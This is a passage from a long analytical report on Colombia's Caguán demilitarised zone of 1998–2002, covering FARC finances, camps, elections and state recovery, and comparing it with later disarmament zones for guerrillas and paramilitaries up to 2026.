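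Residents agreed that there was more coca than before but disagreed about the cause. The president of the community council thought people planted it because they needed money, and that the zone was not the main reason. A couple on the other side of the river said coca growing would have increased anyway. Another family gave up coca in 1985, after a price crash left them in debt, and returned to it when raising pigs stopped paying. Higuera-Mendieta found no municipal coca figures from before 2000, which rules out a proper comparison with the years before the zone.

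More is known about FARC taxes in Cartagena del Chairá, the neighbouring municipality that the army had briefly cleared in 1997. Vásquez writes in *El medio y bajo Caguán*, a regional history of the coca economy, that the municipality functioned as part of the zone although it lay outside. The FARC had previously taxed growers by the area they planted. By 2000 it was also taxing buyers around 15 per cent on each kilo of coca paste, and it exchanged coca for weapons. Controlling the trade also kept out buyers with paramilitary connections. The single authorised buyer in La Macarena suggests a similar system inside the zone, but the 15 per cent rate is from Cartagena del Chairá.

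The FARC asked the government to withdraw its forces from Cartagena del Chairá as well, for a five-year trial in which farmers would replace coca with other crops under FARC direction and with foreign money. The government replied that such a trial could take place within the existing zone. The proposal may have been sincere, but it would also have given the FARC formal control of one of its main sources of income.

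The FARC also taxed legal businesses. Bars in La Macarena sometimes ran out of beer because the guerrillas banned it when bottlers refused to pay a "revolutionary tax". Ceballos Bedoya and colleagues say the FARC summoned traders and ranchers from surrounding municipalities into the zone to pay extortion, and pressed landowners to sell cheaply or leave. Both claims fit the way the FARC operated elsewhere, but they rest on anonymous interviews with San Vicente residents in October 2016, which are weaker evidence than what Human Rights Watch heard in the zone at the time.

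### Roads

On 31 October 2000 a bus reached La Macarena for the first time since the town was founded in 1953. It came from San Vicente on a road that the FARC had built during the talks. Until then, goods had come in by air or river. Espinosa and Ruiz found that food had become cheaper and that mechanics, petrol stations and street traders had appeared. One couple called the road the greatest benefit of the clearance.

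The FARC was also building a road north to Vista Hermosa, through a national park. The Spanish parish priest defended the road because farmers could not make a living from crops other than coca without a way to get them to market. People joked that when it was finished, the town's leading citizens would put up a statue of Mono Jojoy in the main square.

*La tierra no basta* (2017), a study by the state's Centro Nacional de Memoria Histórica, recounts that settlers in Caquetá had been organising to build their own roads and schools since the 1950s. The FARC was thus meeting an old demand that the state had neglected, but it relied partly on forced labour. Vásquez describes civilians working long days on a road linking Meta, Guaviare and Caquetá as punishment for breaking guerrilla rules or, in some cases, for beating their wives. The roads also had a military use, and guerrillas drove around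 La Macarena in expensive pickup trucks.

The president of the community council complained that the town still had no sewers after two years and that the road had mainly helped people who already had money.

### Training and weapons

The best physical evidence comes from February 2002, when the FARC had just left its camps. The Los Angeles Times' *Emptied Camps Show Rebels Prepped for War* describes a reporter's one-day tour of them. One camp stood just behind the huts at Los Pozos where the negotiators had met. It had bunks, a rack for servicing stolen four-wheel drives and a classroom for lessons in radio communications. Someone had written on the blackboard about fighting a guerrilla war against the Americans if they intervened.

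Another camp, belonging to the regional commander Joaquín Gómez, had curving trenches about five feet deep. Its obstacle course covered roughly an acre and included a mock house front that would have been useful for practising assaults. A notebook on the ground contained a table listing aircraft speeds and how to aim at each type.

At a roadblock about 19 miles from Los Pozos, a commander who called himself Pija told the reporter, "The demilitarized zone was useful for us. We prepared ourselves politically and militarily." He said the FARC was now sending troops to parts of the country that were new to it. With his side facing an army offensive, he had good reason to exaggerate its strength, but the trenches and the obstacle course support his general claim.

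The FARC clearly trained for war in the zone while it was negotiating. The camps do not show how many people trained there, or how much of the training was new, since the group already had its officers' school in the region. The FARC probably benefited mainly because it could build fixed facilities, with electricity and in some cases their own petrol stations, without fear of a raid. The terms of the grant did not forbid any of this.

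The evidence on weapons is thinner. The guerrillas had carried off nearly everything, and the reporter found only a wooden rifle and a handful of bullets. Crimes of War's *Negotiating for Peace, Planning for War*, a journalistic account written during the talks, asserts that the FARC used the zone to resupply but gives no evidence. The army set up controls around San Vicente from 1999 to keep arms and explosives out, which shows that it suspected smuggling but doesn't prove that any occurred. The best support is Vásquez's account of the FARC trading coca for arms, although he is describing Cartagena del Chairá, which was outside the zone.

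### Attacks from the zone

General Javier Hernán Arias commanded the army brigade in Florencia, the capital of Caquetá, in 2000 and 2001. He told Ceballos Bedoya and colleagues that the FARC trained freely in the zone and then came out looking for combat, and that battles on its edge could last two weeks. Vásquez agrees in part, finding that violence fell in San Vicente and Cartagena del Chairá during the talks while the FARC moved the fighting into neighbouring areas, such as the Ariari region to the north and the Andean foothills of Caquetá.

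This would be expected if the FARC was using the zone as a base, but the army's evidence is less clear than its conclusion. Its history lists 23 FARC attacks on police in Caquetá between 1999 and 2002. Thirteen were in the northern half of the department, which includes San Vicente, nine were in the south, and one was in Florencia. On 10 July 1999 the FARC attacked El Doncello in the north and Valparaíso in the south at the same time. It could evidently fight well away from the zone, as it had before 1998. The list gives the place of each attack but not where the attackers came from or went afterwards.

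The withdrawal also put more soldiers on the zone's border. The Cazadores Battalion moved from San Vicente to Puerto Rico, where the FARC harassed it constantly. Some of this fighting might otherwise have taken place around the battalion's old base.

In December 2000 gunmen stopped a convoy on a road outside the zone and killed seven people, including Diego Turbay Cote, who chaired the peace commission in the lower house of Congress, and his mother. According to Human Rights Watch, he was on his way to meet the FARC's leaders in Los Pozos, but according to the army history he was going to a mayor's inauguration in Puerto Rico. The FARC denied responsibility, but prosecutors called the evidence against its Teófilo Forero column "decisive". The same column had detained the Gnostics in 1999, so it was active in and around the zone, but it is harder to establish whether it planned this attack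 inside the zone.

The zone's value as a refuge is clearer from the hijacking of September 2000, after which the FARC refused to hand over the hijacker.

### Local elections

Higuera-Mendieta tried to measure how FARC control affected local politics. His main outcome measure was the winning mayor's share of the vote, since he reasoned that only the strongest politicians, or those acceptable to the guerrillas, can compete where an armed group dominates. The FARC had banned campaigns for mayor and governor.

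His method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time in two groups. Suppose the winner's average share rose from 50 to 60 per cent in the zone's municipalities and from 50 to 53 per cent in the rest of Colombia. The estimated effect would be 10 minus 3, or 7 percentage points. This removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups, such as remoteness, but it only works if the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the zone. The study also adjusts for population, altitude, informal land ownership and guerrilla presence.

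| Outcome | 1997 and 2000 together | 1997 alone | 2000 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning mayor's vote share | +26.7 points | +39.2 points | −11.9 points |
| Leading party's share in council elections | +11.3 points | +14.1 points | −1.6 points (not significant) |
| Chance that the mayor's office changed party | +3.5 points (not significant) | −19.0 points (not significant) | +30.2 points (weakly significant) |

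The combined figure of about 27 points comes entirely from the 1997 election, a year before the zone existed, so it doesn't show that the zone helped dominant politicians. The estimate for 2000, the only one of the two elections held while the zone existed, has the opposite sign.

Higuera-Mendieta counts 1997 because he is interested in FARC control, which began before the clearance. That is reasonable for his question, but the combined figure cannot be an estimate of the zone's effect. If the zone is the treatment, the 1997 result suggests that the five municipalities were not moving in parallel with the rest of the country beforehand. Including 1997 also makes the fall in 2000 look larger than it was, because each regression keeps all the years and so compares 2000 with a period that includes the unusually high shares of 1997.

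The sample is also very small, with only 23 mayoral results from the zone's five municipalities across all the elections from 1988 to 2011. In at least one of these, the winner took every vote. Winners elsewhere averaged about 52 per cent, so a single unopposed candidate could raise the average of five municipalities by nearly ten points. Standard significance tests tend to overstate certainty when so few places receive the treatment.

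Higuera-Mendieta attributes the fall in 2000 to the FARC's hostility to the Liberal Party, especially to the Turbay family, which had long dominated politics in Caquetá. The FARC had attacked Liberals before then, but the killing of Diego Turbay came after the 2000 vote, and four of the five municipalities are in Meta, not Caquetá. The study gives some reason to think that local politics in these municipalities was already unusual before the army left. It also provides weak evidence that, while the zone existed, mayors won by smaller margins and their offices changed party more often.

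## Whether the Caguán years strengthened the FARC or the Colombian state

The FARC trained, taxed and built fixed camps in the Caguán zone, and it was ready to fight when the talks ended. But the state was also preparing, so its gains must be compared with the FARC's. Colombia had between 15 and 16 soldiers and police for every FARC fighter in 2000, and about 50 by 2008. The state clearly had the upper hand in the years after the zone ended, but it is much less clear whether the zone helped it get there.

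### Growth before the zone

The FARC grew from about 1,000 fighters in 1982 to 18,000 in 2000, according to *The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia* (Saskiewicz, 2005), a master's thesis by a US Air Force captain who drew partly on documents captured by the Colombian military. That is about 17 per cent a year, a rate that would have produced 38 per cent growth between 1998 and 2000 even without the zone. The FARC kept to this trend if it had 13,000 fighters when the army left the Caguán, but if it had 10,000, it grew by 80 per cent in two years, about twice as much as the trend would predict. Estimates for 1998 are too rough to show which happened, and growth was surely uneven, so any claim that the zone did or did not speed up recruitment rests on an uncertain starting figure.

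The FARC's greatest victories also came before the zone. In August 1996 it overran an army base at Las Delicias, in the southern department of Putumayo, and captured most of the soldiers it later freed in return for the 1997 clearance. It took the mountain post of Patascoy in December 1997, routed an army battalion at El Billar in March 1998 and overran the police base at Miraflores that August. On 1 November 1998, six days before the Caguán zone took effect, it seized Mitú, the capital of the department of Vaupés, and the army took about three days to recover it. The FARC had to gather hundreds of fighters in one place for these attacks, and it did so without any territory that the state had promised to leave alone.

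The army was in poor condition. *El ejército colombiano durante el período Samper*, by Dávila Ladrón de Guevara, Escobedo and colleagues, examines its performance under Ernesto Samper, president from 1994 to 1998. The working hypothesis was that the army had partly lost its leading role as the holder of the state's monopoly on force, and that in several regions it had stood aside while guerrillas and paramilitaries fought each other. This was the starting point of unfinished research, so it is weaker evidence than a finding, but it is consistent with the army's defeats.

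The police were missing from much of the country too. *Plan Colombia* (2008), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, counts 169 municipalities that had no police presence in 2000 and later gained one with American help. The five municipalities of the Caguán zone were therefore a small part of the territory where the state was weak or absent, though they were unusual because the state had left them by agreement.

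### Coca money

Saskiewicz attributes the FARC's growth largely to the drug trade and other illegal business. The timing supports this. *Geografía de los Cultivos Ilícitos y Conflicto Armado en Colombia* (Díaz and Sánchez, 2004) reports that the area under coca in Colombia rose from 37,500 hectares in 1992 to 144,807 in 2001. The total for Colombia, Peru and Bolivia stayed near 200,000 hectares throughout the 1990s, but eradication and the closing of smuggling routes pushed the crop out of Peru and Bolivia, so Colombia's share rose from 19 per cent in 1990 to 72 per cent in 2001. Much of the FARC's new income therefore came from a regional shift that began years before the zone and would have continued without it.

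Díaz and Sánchez also examined whether coca spread the war or the war spread coca. They matched municipalities where armed groups were active with similar ones where none were active, and compared how much coca farmers grew in each. They found that armed activity explained a large share of coca growing, while coca explained only a small share of the armed conflict. This finding is compatible with Saskiewicz's claim, although the two seem to conflict. The FARC could earn money from coca in one municipality and spend it on fighting in another, and a comparison between municipalities would miss that.

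Their result gives some support to critics of the zone. If armed control brings coca, three years of undisturbed control should have brought more of it. Saskiewicz writes that the FARC used the zone to cultivate 35,000 hectares of coca, which would be nearly a quarter of the national total for 2001 on less than 4 per cent of the country's land. However, some of that coca was probably there before 1998, and the figure does not separate it from later planting.

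### The yearly figures

*Algunas consideraciones cuanti evolucion reciente del conflicto en Colombia* (2008) gives combined yearly estimates from 2002 for the FARC and the National Liberation Army (ELN), the country's second-largest guerrilla group. The FARC figures for 2000 come from Saskiewicz, and those for the security forces and American aid come from GAO. The 2008 FARC estimate comes from MercoPress (2008), a news agency that covered the audit's release.

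| Year | Guerrilla fighters | Soldiers and police | US security aid, by fiscal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | FARC: more than 10,000 | | |
| 2000 | FARC: 18,000 | 279,000 | $818 million |
| 2001 | | | $233 million |
| 2002 | FARC and ELN: 20,600 | | $396 million |
| 2003 | FARC and ELN: 19,387 | | $608 million |
| 2004 | FARC and ELN: 17,003 | | $618 million |
| 2005 | FARC and ELN: 14,841 | | $586 million |
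| 2006 | FARC and ELN: 13,799 | | $587 million |
| 2007 | FARC and ELN: 12,499 | 415,000 | $591 million |
| 2008 | FARC: about 8,000 | | $423 million (estimate) |

Guerrilla totals are much less certain than their exact figures suggest. WikiLeaks' *cable 04BOGOTA3545* (2004), a leaked report from the US embassy in Bogotá, warned that nobody would ever know the exact size of Colombia's armed groups. The defence ministry left support networks out of its estimates, and government bodies tended to produce figures that reflected their own responsibilities. Incentives can also affect the count, since an army asking for money benefits from a high figure and a government claiming success from a low one. The sources also disagree. GAO reports that the FARC lost about half its fighters after Plan Colombia began, which implies a starting strength of 16,000 if it ended with 8,000. Other estimates since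 1990 never exceed 17,000.

All these sources report that the guerrillas shrank after 2002, and the fall is too large for counting errors to explain easily. The table is weakest for 1998 to 2002, the years that matter most for judging the zone.

Kidnapping figures have similar limits. Human Rights Watch's *Kidnappings* reports that the Colombian group País Libre attributed 936 kidnappings in 2002 to the FARC, at least 776 to the ELN and 180 to groups allied with the paramilitaries. The zone existed for only the first seven weeks of that year, so the FARC could kidnap on a huge scale without it, as the ELN did with no comparable zone. These counts leave out victims whose families never reported the crime, and one year of figures isn't enough to tell whether closing the zone made any difference.

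GAO cites Colombian government reports that kidnappings and murders both fell by at least a third between 2000 and 2007, and that attacks on oil pipelines fell almost to zero. Murder is a poor measure of the war because most murders in Colombia had nothing to do with it. Pipeline attacks are a better measure of guerrilla activity, but the United States was paying to protect the Caño Limón–Coveñas pipeline in particular, so the guerrillas may have switched to easier targets.

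### What the state did with the same years

Pastrana announced Plan Colombia, a six-year, $7.5 billion programme to halve illegal drug production and win back territory from armed groups, in the autumn of 1999, when the zone was almost a year old. The US Congress approved its contribution in July 2000, 20 months after the zone opened, and set aside more for security that year than in any later year.

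American aid went mainly into air mobility. By 2008 the United States had provided the Colombian army's aviation brigade with 72 helicopters, along with pilot support, maintenance and other services. It had also equipped and trained a counternarcotics brigade and several mobile units. The helicopters probably mattered more than one would expect from their number, because many posts the FARC overran before 1998 were remote and the army had struggled to reinforce them. A commander who can move troops by air does not need a garrison in every town, and guerrillas who mass for an attack risk meeting those troops when they withdraw.

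Until 2002, Colombia could use American counternarcotics aid only in operations connected to drugs. GAO explains that Congress gave Colombia "expanded authority" that year to use American equipment against groups that the United States classed as terrorist, as well as against drug traffickers. The earlier restriction was looser in practice than on paper, because the FARC taxed and protected the coca trade, but it limited how the army could use its new helicopters for most of the time the zone existed.

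About 70 per cent of the US security aid that Congress appropriated for 2000–2008 was for fiscal years that began after the zone had closed, though GAO cautions that the agencies may not have spent all of it. The Colombian state also paid for much of its own recovery. When it launched a follow-on plan for 2007–2013, it pledged about $44 billion, while the US government proposed to contribute about $4 billion.

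The army's return to the zone in February 2002 is a reasonable test of how far reform had come. The army retook the towns, which the FARC had already left, but not the countryside. Although the state was stronger than in 1998, it still could not retake all the territory it had ceded.

### Plan Patriota and the FARC's retreat

Álvaro Uribe, who had campaigned against the zone, won the presidential election of May 2002 in the first round. In its security policy of June 2003, his government planned to recover territory in three steps. Soldiers would drive an armed group out of an area ("clear"), police and soldiers would keep order while other state institutions arrived ("hold"), and civilian government would then take over most of the work ("consolidate").

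The main military campaign, Plan Patriota, began that month around Bogotá. In mid-2004 the military moved on to the departments of Caquetá, Guaviare and Meta, which included all of the former Caguán zone. A new joint task force, Omega, based at Larandia in Caquetá, coordinated the army, air force and marines there. This was the state's first sustained offensive in the region since it had closed the zone more than two years earlier.

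The combined strength of the FARC and the ELN fell by 6 per cent between 2002 and 2003, and by about 12 per cent in each of the next two years. The timing fits Plan Patriota, though the figures cover the whole country and both groups. According to defence ministry figures in the embassy cable, about 2,000 FARC and ELN members deserted between January 2003 and March 2004. The army was also killing and capturing guerrillas, so the groups must have been recruiting heavily to shrink so slowly.

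The FARC's earlier growth may have made it more fragile. Saskiewicz found that its newer recruits were often capable fighters with little political education, partly because commanders had no time to indoctrinate them during intense fighting. Such recruits may be quicker to leave when conditions get worse. Hanson similarly found that rebels in north-east India could gain numbers during a truce while losing discipline, although the FARC's problem seems to have come as much from war as from the zone.

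The FARC's retreat was also partly deliberate. Saskiewicz calls its refusal to meet the army's advance between 2003 and 2005 a "strategic withdrawal", and in December 2005 he still considered the FARC Latin America's most powerful insurgency. Guerrillas who avoid battle can look weaker than they are, but by 2008 the FARC had lost too many fighters for strategy alone to explain its retreat.

The FARC became weaker because the state made it harder to keep territory and fighters and to collect drug profits, not because the drug trade collapsed. American estimates put Colombia's coca crop 15 per cent higher in 2006 than in 2000, although analysts surveyed more land from 2004 and may have found coca they had previously missed. Cocaine output was harder to judge. The White House drug policy office later revised its estimates downwards and concluded that production had fallen by almost a quarter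 between 2001 and 2007, but even at that level coca could still bring in plenty of money.

The state gained ground slowly in the old zone. In October 2008 GAO still described La Macarena, one of the five municipalities, as a traditional FARC stronghold. By then the government had launched a new offensive there. In October 2007 it had also begun a plan to bring in police, courts and development projects alongside the troops, which it hoped to use as a model for ten other regions. US embassy officials warned that the country's security gains would become irreversible only when armed groups were a matter for the police rather than the military.

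### Who gained from the zone

Critics of the zone argue that Pastrana gave the FARC a base for war. Saskiewicz calls the FARC's participation in the talks disingenuous. Crimes of War reported that the FARC was using the area as a rearguard while it planned a "first great offensive", an attack on Bogotá from the east and south. A commander named Buendía said the FARC knew how many men and how many millions of dollars it would need. The camps the FARC left behind in 2002 support the claim that it prepared for war in the zone.

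This argument works better as a criticism of the terms than as an explanation of the FARC's power. The FARC already dominated much of the area before 1998 and had won its largest battles without a protected zone. It benefited from using the towns and being free from raids, but its planned offensive against the capital never took place. The retired US general Fred Woerner dismissed the idea at the time as "Disneyland South", pointing out that El Salvador's guerrillas had failed to take San Salvador in a similar attack. The army pushed the FARC back in the years that followed, which should have been much harder if the zone had given the group a decisive advantage.

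The zone may still have harmed the state, which might have recovered sooner if the FARC had spent those three years under pressure. But in 1998 the army had just lost a string of battles, and another offensive by that army would probably not have achieved much in the Caguán. The zone therefore seems to have done only modest damage to the state's military position, at least compared with the harm it did to the people who lived there.

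Pastrana's defenders argue that the talks gave the state time to rebuild the army and made the FARC lose its public support. The timing partly supports this, since the state designed Plan Colombia, won American money and began to expand its forces while the zone existed. But the army got no rest, because there was no ceasefire and the two sides kept fighting across the rest of the country. Withdrawing from five municipalities also freed few soldiers for use elsewhere. The zone could have given the state time only if the FARC would have attacked more without it, and there is little evidence of that.

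The aid also had other causes. Washington had fallen out with Samper over drug money in his election campaign and cancelled his visa, so any successor without that history would have found it easier to ask for help. Colombia's growing share of the world's coca gave Congress a reason to fund the aid whether or not Pastrana was talking to the FARC. The talks may have made a military aid package easier to defend abroad, because Pastrana could say he had tried peace first, but that does not show that the zone made the army's recovery possible.

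The argument about public opinion is better. The talks, for which the government had given up a large territory, gave the FARC a national audience, but it kidnapped politicians and hijacked an airliner during the negotiations. Voters then elected the candidate who promised to fight. The FARC had wanted a different outcome and was organising a political movement, the Bolivarian Movement for a New Colombia, among unions, students and neighbourhood committees. It kept the movement secret because state forces and paramilitaries had murdered members of the Patriotic Union, an earlier party linked to the FARC.

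Uribe's victory is still an imperfect measure of how the zone affected public opinion. The FARC's kidnapping would have angered voters anyway, and few Colombians outside its strongholds had ever supported the group. The zone probably increased that anger by letting the public compare the government's concession with the FARC's conduct. The benefit to the state was largely accidental, since Pastrana had offered the territory to win trust and lost much of his popularity defending it.

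Both sides negotiated while preparing for war. Crimes of War took this view about two years into the talks, before either side had revealed its intentions. The FARC wanted to run the government and was not interested in a few cabinet posts. The state was seeking helicopters from Washington while it discussed employment policy in Los Pozos. Each side could reasonably treat the other's preparations as proof of bad faith, and each had good reason to continue its own. The state gained more because it could expand by raising taxes, borrowing and calling on a rich ally, while the FARC depended on coca, ransoms and recruits who were increasingly likely to leave.

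A comparison of only the FARC and the state leaves out the paramilitaries, who were growing before the zone existed and kept growing while it lasted. They attacked the FARC's supposed supporters as well as its fighters. Colombia's Truth Commission, in its 2022 final report, attributed about 45 per cent of the conflict's killings between 1985 and 2018 to paramilitaries and 21 per cent to the FARC. *Algunas consideraciones* argues that the war makes more sense as one between the guerrillas and the combined army and paramilitaries than as one between the army and all irregular groups. On that view, the official size of the security forces understates the forces the FARC faced around 2000.

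Paramilitary violence may well have done as much as the army to limit the FARC in those years, particularly where soldiers stood aside. It explains the FARC's later decline less well. The main paramilitary federation began to demobilise under a process that started in 2003, and if it had been the chief restraint on the FARC, the guerrillas should have recovered as its units disbanded. Instead, the FARC's numbers fell fastest between 2003 and 2005. This evidence is not conclusive, because some paramilitaries stayed armed or regrouped, and the FARC could not quickly replace the civilians and local networks it had lost to them. But by then the army was doing far more of the fighting, including in the countryside around the Caguán.

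## Colombia's smaller zones for disarming groups, from 1989 to the present

The Caguán zone was an exception in Colombia. Between 1989 and 1994 the government agreed on much smaller areas with six other guerrilla groups, and all six disarmed. It has since used similar zones for paramilitaries, the FARC and, in 2026, FARC dissidents. Most of these zones ended better than the Caguán did, but it is hard to say how much the zones themselves contributed to that.

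### The camps of 1989–1994

The figures below come from Fundación Ideas para la Paz. Quintín Lame was an Indigenous guerrilla movement from Cauca, the CRS (Socialist Renewal Current) had split from the ELN, and the Francisco Garnica Front consisted of EPL dissidents.

| Group | Fighters in camp | Camp opened | Final agreement | Foreign witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-19 | 900 | March 1989 | March 1990 | Socialist International |
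| PRT | 200 | August 1990 | January 1991 | None listed |
| EPL | 2,000 | August 1990 | February 1991 | Spanish Socialist Workers' Party, Socialist International |
| Quintín Lame | 157 | March 1991 | May 1991 | World Council of Indigenous Peoples |
| CRS | 300 | December 1993 | April 1994 | Dutch ambassador |
| Francisco Garnica Front | 150 | June 1994 | June 1994 | None listed |

The M-19 declared a unilateral nationwide ceasefire before its fighters gathered, so the army could stop operations around Santo Domingo without exposing other places to attack. By contrast, the FARC and the army kept fighting everywhere outside the Caguán.

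The PRT's camp was the most tightly controlled. The government was responsible for the fighters' safety and decided who could enter, and the surrounding area had five neutral points and two army checkpoints. The guerrillas could still rest and talk there, but they would have struggled to bring captives or weapons past the soldiers.

The EPL had ten times as many fighters, spread over camps in five departments. It set up protection points around each camp, and a neutral strip lay beyond them where neither soldiers nor guerrillas patrolled. The strip made accidental clashes less likely and violations easy to recognise, because any patrol there broke the terms.

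The government promised the EPL's fighters food, health care and lodging, and gave Quintín Lame similar guarantees of food and health care. These supplies mattered because guerrillas usually lived on what they could tax or extort from the people around them, and 2,000 idle fighters without rations would probably have kept doing so.

Quintín Lame agreed to end its war before its fighters entered their camp. The agreement of 6 March 1991 provided for the camp, a date for giving up weapons permanently and the choice of spokesmen. The fighters gathered four days later and disarmed on 31 May. In return, the government agreed to review development programmes for the local Indigenous reserve, whose people the movement said it was fighting for.

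The dates were sometimes flexible. The EPL's camps stayed open for about three months after the final agreement, presumably because 2,000 people could not return to civilian life at once. The foundation lists disarmament as the purpose of every camp except the Francisco Garnica Front's, which opened for peace negotiations, though the group agreed to disarm after only 16 days.

Outside supervision was fairly limited by later standards. The Socialist International, a worldwide association of left-wing parties, sent a technical commission to verify the M-19's disarmament. But the World Council of Indigenous Peoples only witnessed the signing of Quintín Lame's final agreement, and the Dutch ambassador witnessed the deal that opened talks with the CRS. The Colombian army and government did most of the monitoring. Because most of these camps had little third-party verification, their success is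 weak evidence for its value.

### The paramilitaries at Ralito

In May 2004, two years after the Caguán zone closed, Uribe's government set aside 368 km² in the municipality of Tierralta for the AUC, the main paramilitary federation. Colombians know the zone as Ralito, after the village of Santa Fe de Ralito. According to the foundation, the zone was meant for holding peace talks and better verifying a ceasefire that the AUC had already declared nationwide. The government suspended arrest warrants there, and the security forces promised to protect the AUC's members.

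Unlike the Caguán, Ralito was small, and the group there had declared a ceasefire. A mission of the Organization of American States (OAS) had a mandate to verify the ceasefire and the later disarmament, whereas the Caguán had no international verification. The government also intended the Ralito zone to last only six months, but later extended it.

The paramilitaries' abuses continued after their ceasefire began, and human rights organisations attributed hundreds of killings in this period to them. Several of the commanders at Ralito were major drug traffickers, and the zone protected them from arrest while they negotiated their sentences. In April 2005 gunmen killed Orlando Benítez, a member of Córdoba's departmental assembly. Prosecutors accused Diego Murillo ("Don Berna"), a commander living in the zone, of ordering the murder. The police pursued him, and he surrendered the next month.

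The Benítez case suggests that a small zone cannot stop a commander who still has armed men elsewhere from ordering a killing by telephone, however many checkpoints surround his house. The guerrilla camps, by contrast, held most of the force, so watching a camp was enough to keep track of most of the group's fighters.

More than 30,000 people had gone through the paramilitary demobilisation by 2006, but enough men, money and smuggling routes remained for new groups to form. The most important was the Clan del Golfo. *El Clan del Golfo / EGC* (González Perafán, 2026) traces it to the AUC's "partial demobilisation". By April 2026, González Perafán considered it the armed group with the most territory and money in Colombia.

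### The FARC's disarmament in 2017

The FARC accepted small, supervised zones in a ceasefire and disarmament accord of June 2016, but its fighters moved into them only after the final peace agreement that November. In early 2017, about 7,000 fighters gathered at 26 sites. Unarmed United Nations observers monitored the sites with representatives of the government and the FARC. A one-kilometre-wide strip around each site was off limits to both soldiers and armed guerrillas.

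The UN mission registered the guerrillas' weapons, locked them in containers and later removed them from the sites. It also recovered weapons that the FARC had hidden in the countryside. By September 2017 it had collected 8,994 weapons in all, more than one for every fighter in the zones. The process ran late, partly because the government had not finished many of the camps when the guerrillas arrived, but a foreign organisation counted and held the weapons, which nobody had done in the Caguán.

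One of the new zones was in San Vicente del Caguán, the main town of the FARC's old zone. Unidad para las Víctimas (2018), the state agency for victims of the conflict, monitored events around five of the zones, including this one, and published a weekly log. In one week of March 2017, official activity and emergency assistance were the most common events, while armed actions continued on a smaller scale. A single week cannot establish a trend, but it shows that the zones opened in places where other armed groups were still active or the war had not entirely stopped.

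Some commanders later returned to arms. In August 2019 Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's negotiators, founded a dissident group called Segunda Marquetalia. In his manifesto he described the peace as "betrayed" and cited the murder of about 500 leaders of social movements and 150 guerrillas, according to Delegación del Gobierno Nacional's *Informe de Gestión* (2026), the final report of the officials who later negotiated with the group. Márquez had an interest in blaming the state, but the killings were a real danger to people who had disarmed, and the camps could not protect them once they left.

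### The zone in Valle del Guamuez

President Petro's government called its version a "temporary location zone". The current law allows such zones only at an advanced stage of a peace process, according to the text quoted in *Decreto No. 0603 del 13 de junio de 2026* (2026). Pastrana, by contrast, cleared the territory in the Caguán before the talks began.

The first zone was for the CNEB, which split from Márquez's organisation in November 2024. The CNEB had about 1,800 to 2,000 armed members and combined a force in the department of Nariño with the Comandos de la Frontera, who operated mainly in neighbouring Putumayo. The government's delegation refused a bilateral ceasefire throughout. The CNEB had promised a unilateral ceasefire, and no agreement limited army patrols or raids on drug operations.

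The government first tested whether the CNEB was willing to give up equipment. In October and November 2025 the group handed over 14.5 tonnes of war material, including about 1,000 landmines, and an OAS mission observed its destruction. The two sides signed a framework for the zones in December and added protocols on security, logistics, monitoring and early closure.

On 18 June 2026 helicopters collected 99 members of the Comandos from five places and brought them to the new camp in Valle del Guamuez. They surrendered 105 weapons, about 400 magazines and some 25,000 rounds at the entrance. A monitoring body made up of the government, the group and the OAS received the weapons, and the authorities immediately took them to Sogamoso, hundreds of kilometres away. Each fighter signed a certificate of disarmament, and the state's reintegration agency began workshops and interviews to plan the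 fighters' return to civilian life.

Armando Novoa, the government's chief negotiator, told Caracol Radio that month that the zone was "not a Caguán", which suggests that people were already comparing the two. He was plainly right about the terms. The government had not cleared a municipality of troops, and the people inside gave up their weapons on the first day, so they could hardly have used the camp to prepare for war.

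A more serious criticism is that the camp held only about 5 per cent of the group. The other fighters kept their weapons and their territory, which the state had never ceded to the CNEB. Delegación del Gobierno Nacional itself describes the CNEB as having a dominant presence in its areas, where it set rules for daily life that the state should have set. In September 2025 people in one of those areas tried to burn two members of the security forces during an anti-drug operation. The government's negotiators walked out and returned after the group condemned the attack.

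The delegation credits the talks with cutting the homicide rate in Nariño and Putumayo by about half in 2024 and 2025. Some analysts attribute the fall to the group's dominance, since an armed group without local rivals has fewer people to fight. The delegation calls this explanation flippant and says it ignores the lives its agreements saved, but its own figures partly support the analysts. Victims of massacres fell from 46 in 2022 to 28 in 2023, before the first agreement on reducing violence in June 2024. Murders of community leaders fell from 43 in 2022 to 10 in 2024, then doubled in 2025, when the talks produced most of their agreements.

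The figures on child recruitment are more favourable to the talks. Recorded cases rose from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, then fell to 36 in 2025, the year the CNEB reaffirmed a promise not to recruit anyone under 18. The delegation also presents a fall in the number of children leaving armed groups, from 26 in 2022 to 19 in 2025, as a success, but it could equally mean that fewer managed to get out. The camp cannot have caused any of these changes, since nobody moved in until June 2026.

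The zone had opponents nearby as well as in Bogotá. The governor of an Indigenous reserve challenged the resolution that created it in court, and a local judge ordered all activity there to stop. Radio Santa Fe's *Juez anuló fallo que suspendía Ubicación Temporal para diálogos de paz* (2026) reported that an appeal judge annulled that ruling in July because the first court had not brought in everyone with a legitimate interest. The annulment did not settle whether the government had consulted the reserve properly. Residents of San Vicente had made a similar complaint about the Caguán zone, which put them at much greater risk because it had no judges or police.

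### The zones planned for the Clan del Golfo

Petro's government also planned three zones for the Clan del Golfo, which calls itself the Gaitanista Army of Colombia. The two sides agreed on the zones in Qatar on 5 December 2025, and PA-X's *Peace Commitments in Doha* (2025) contains a translation of the agreement. Two zones were to be in the department of Chocó and the third in Tierralta, the municipality that had hosted the paramilitaries at Ralito. Fighters would enter gradually from 1 March 2026. The government would suspend arrest and extradition warrants for them, and the OAS and the two sides would verify compliance.

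The temporary zones for the Clan del Golfo were meant to gather its fighters unarmed, according to Sur's *Diálogo Gobierno*. In May 2026, Samit Vergara reported in *Petro Advances Temporary Concentration Zones for “Clan del Golfo”* that more than 400 were to take part. By then the government had moved the opening to 25 June, and the first list of people to enter had only 29 names.

The attorney general, Luz Adriana Camargo, declined for now to suspend the warrants for those 29. Fiscalía General de la Nación's *Resolución N° 0-0142* (2026) gives her reasons. The government had not shown her what the group had promised or whether it was complying, so she could not conclude that the talks had reached the advanced stage the law required. She also objected to relying on lists the group supplied. She wanted the state to establish who each person was, where they would start and which route they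 would take.

Her resolution usefully describes what verification involves before anyone reaches a camp. An armed group can list a drug trafficker as a member to save him from extradition, or send its least useful members and keep the rest, and checking weapons at the gate would not detect either. The government also had a reasonable case for secrecy, since fighters may not come forward if a leak could expose them to rivals, but Camargo had asked for the information through confidential channels.

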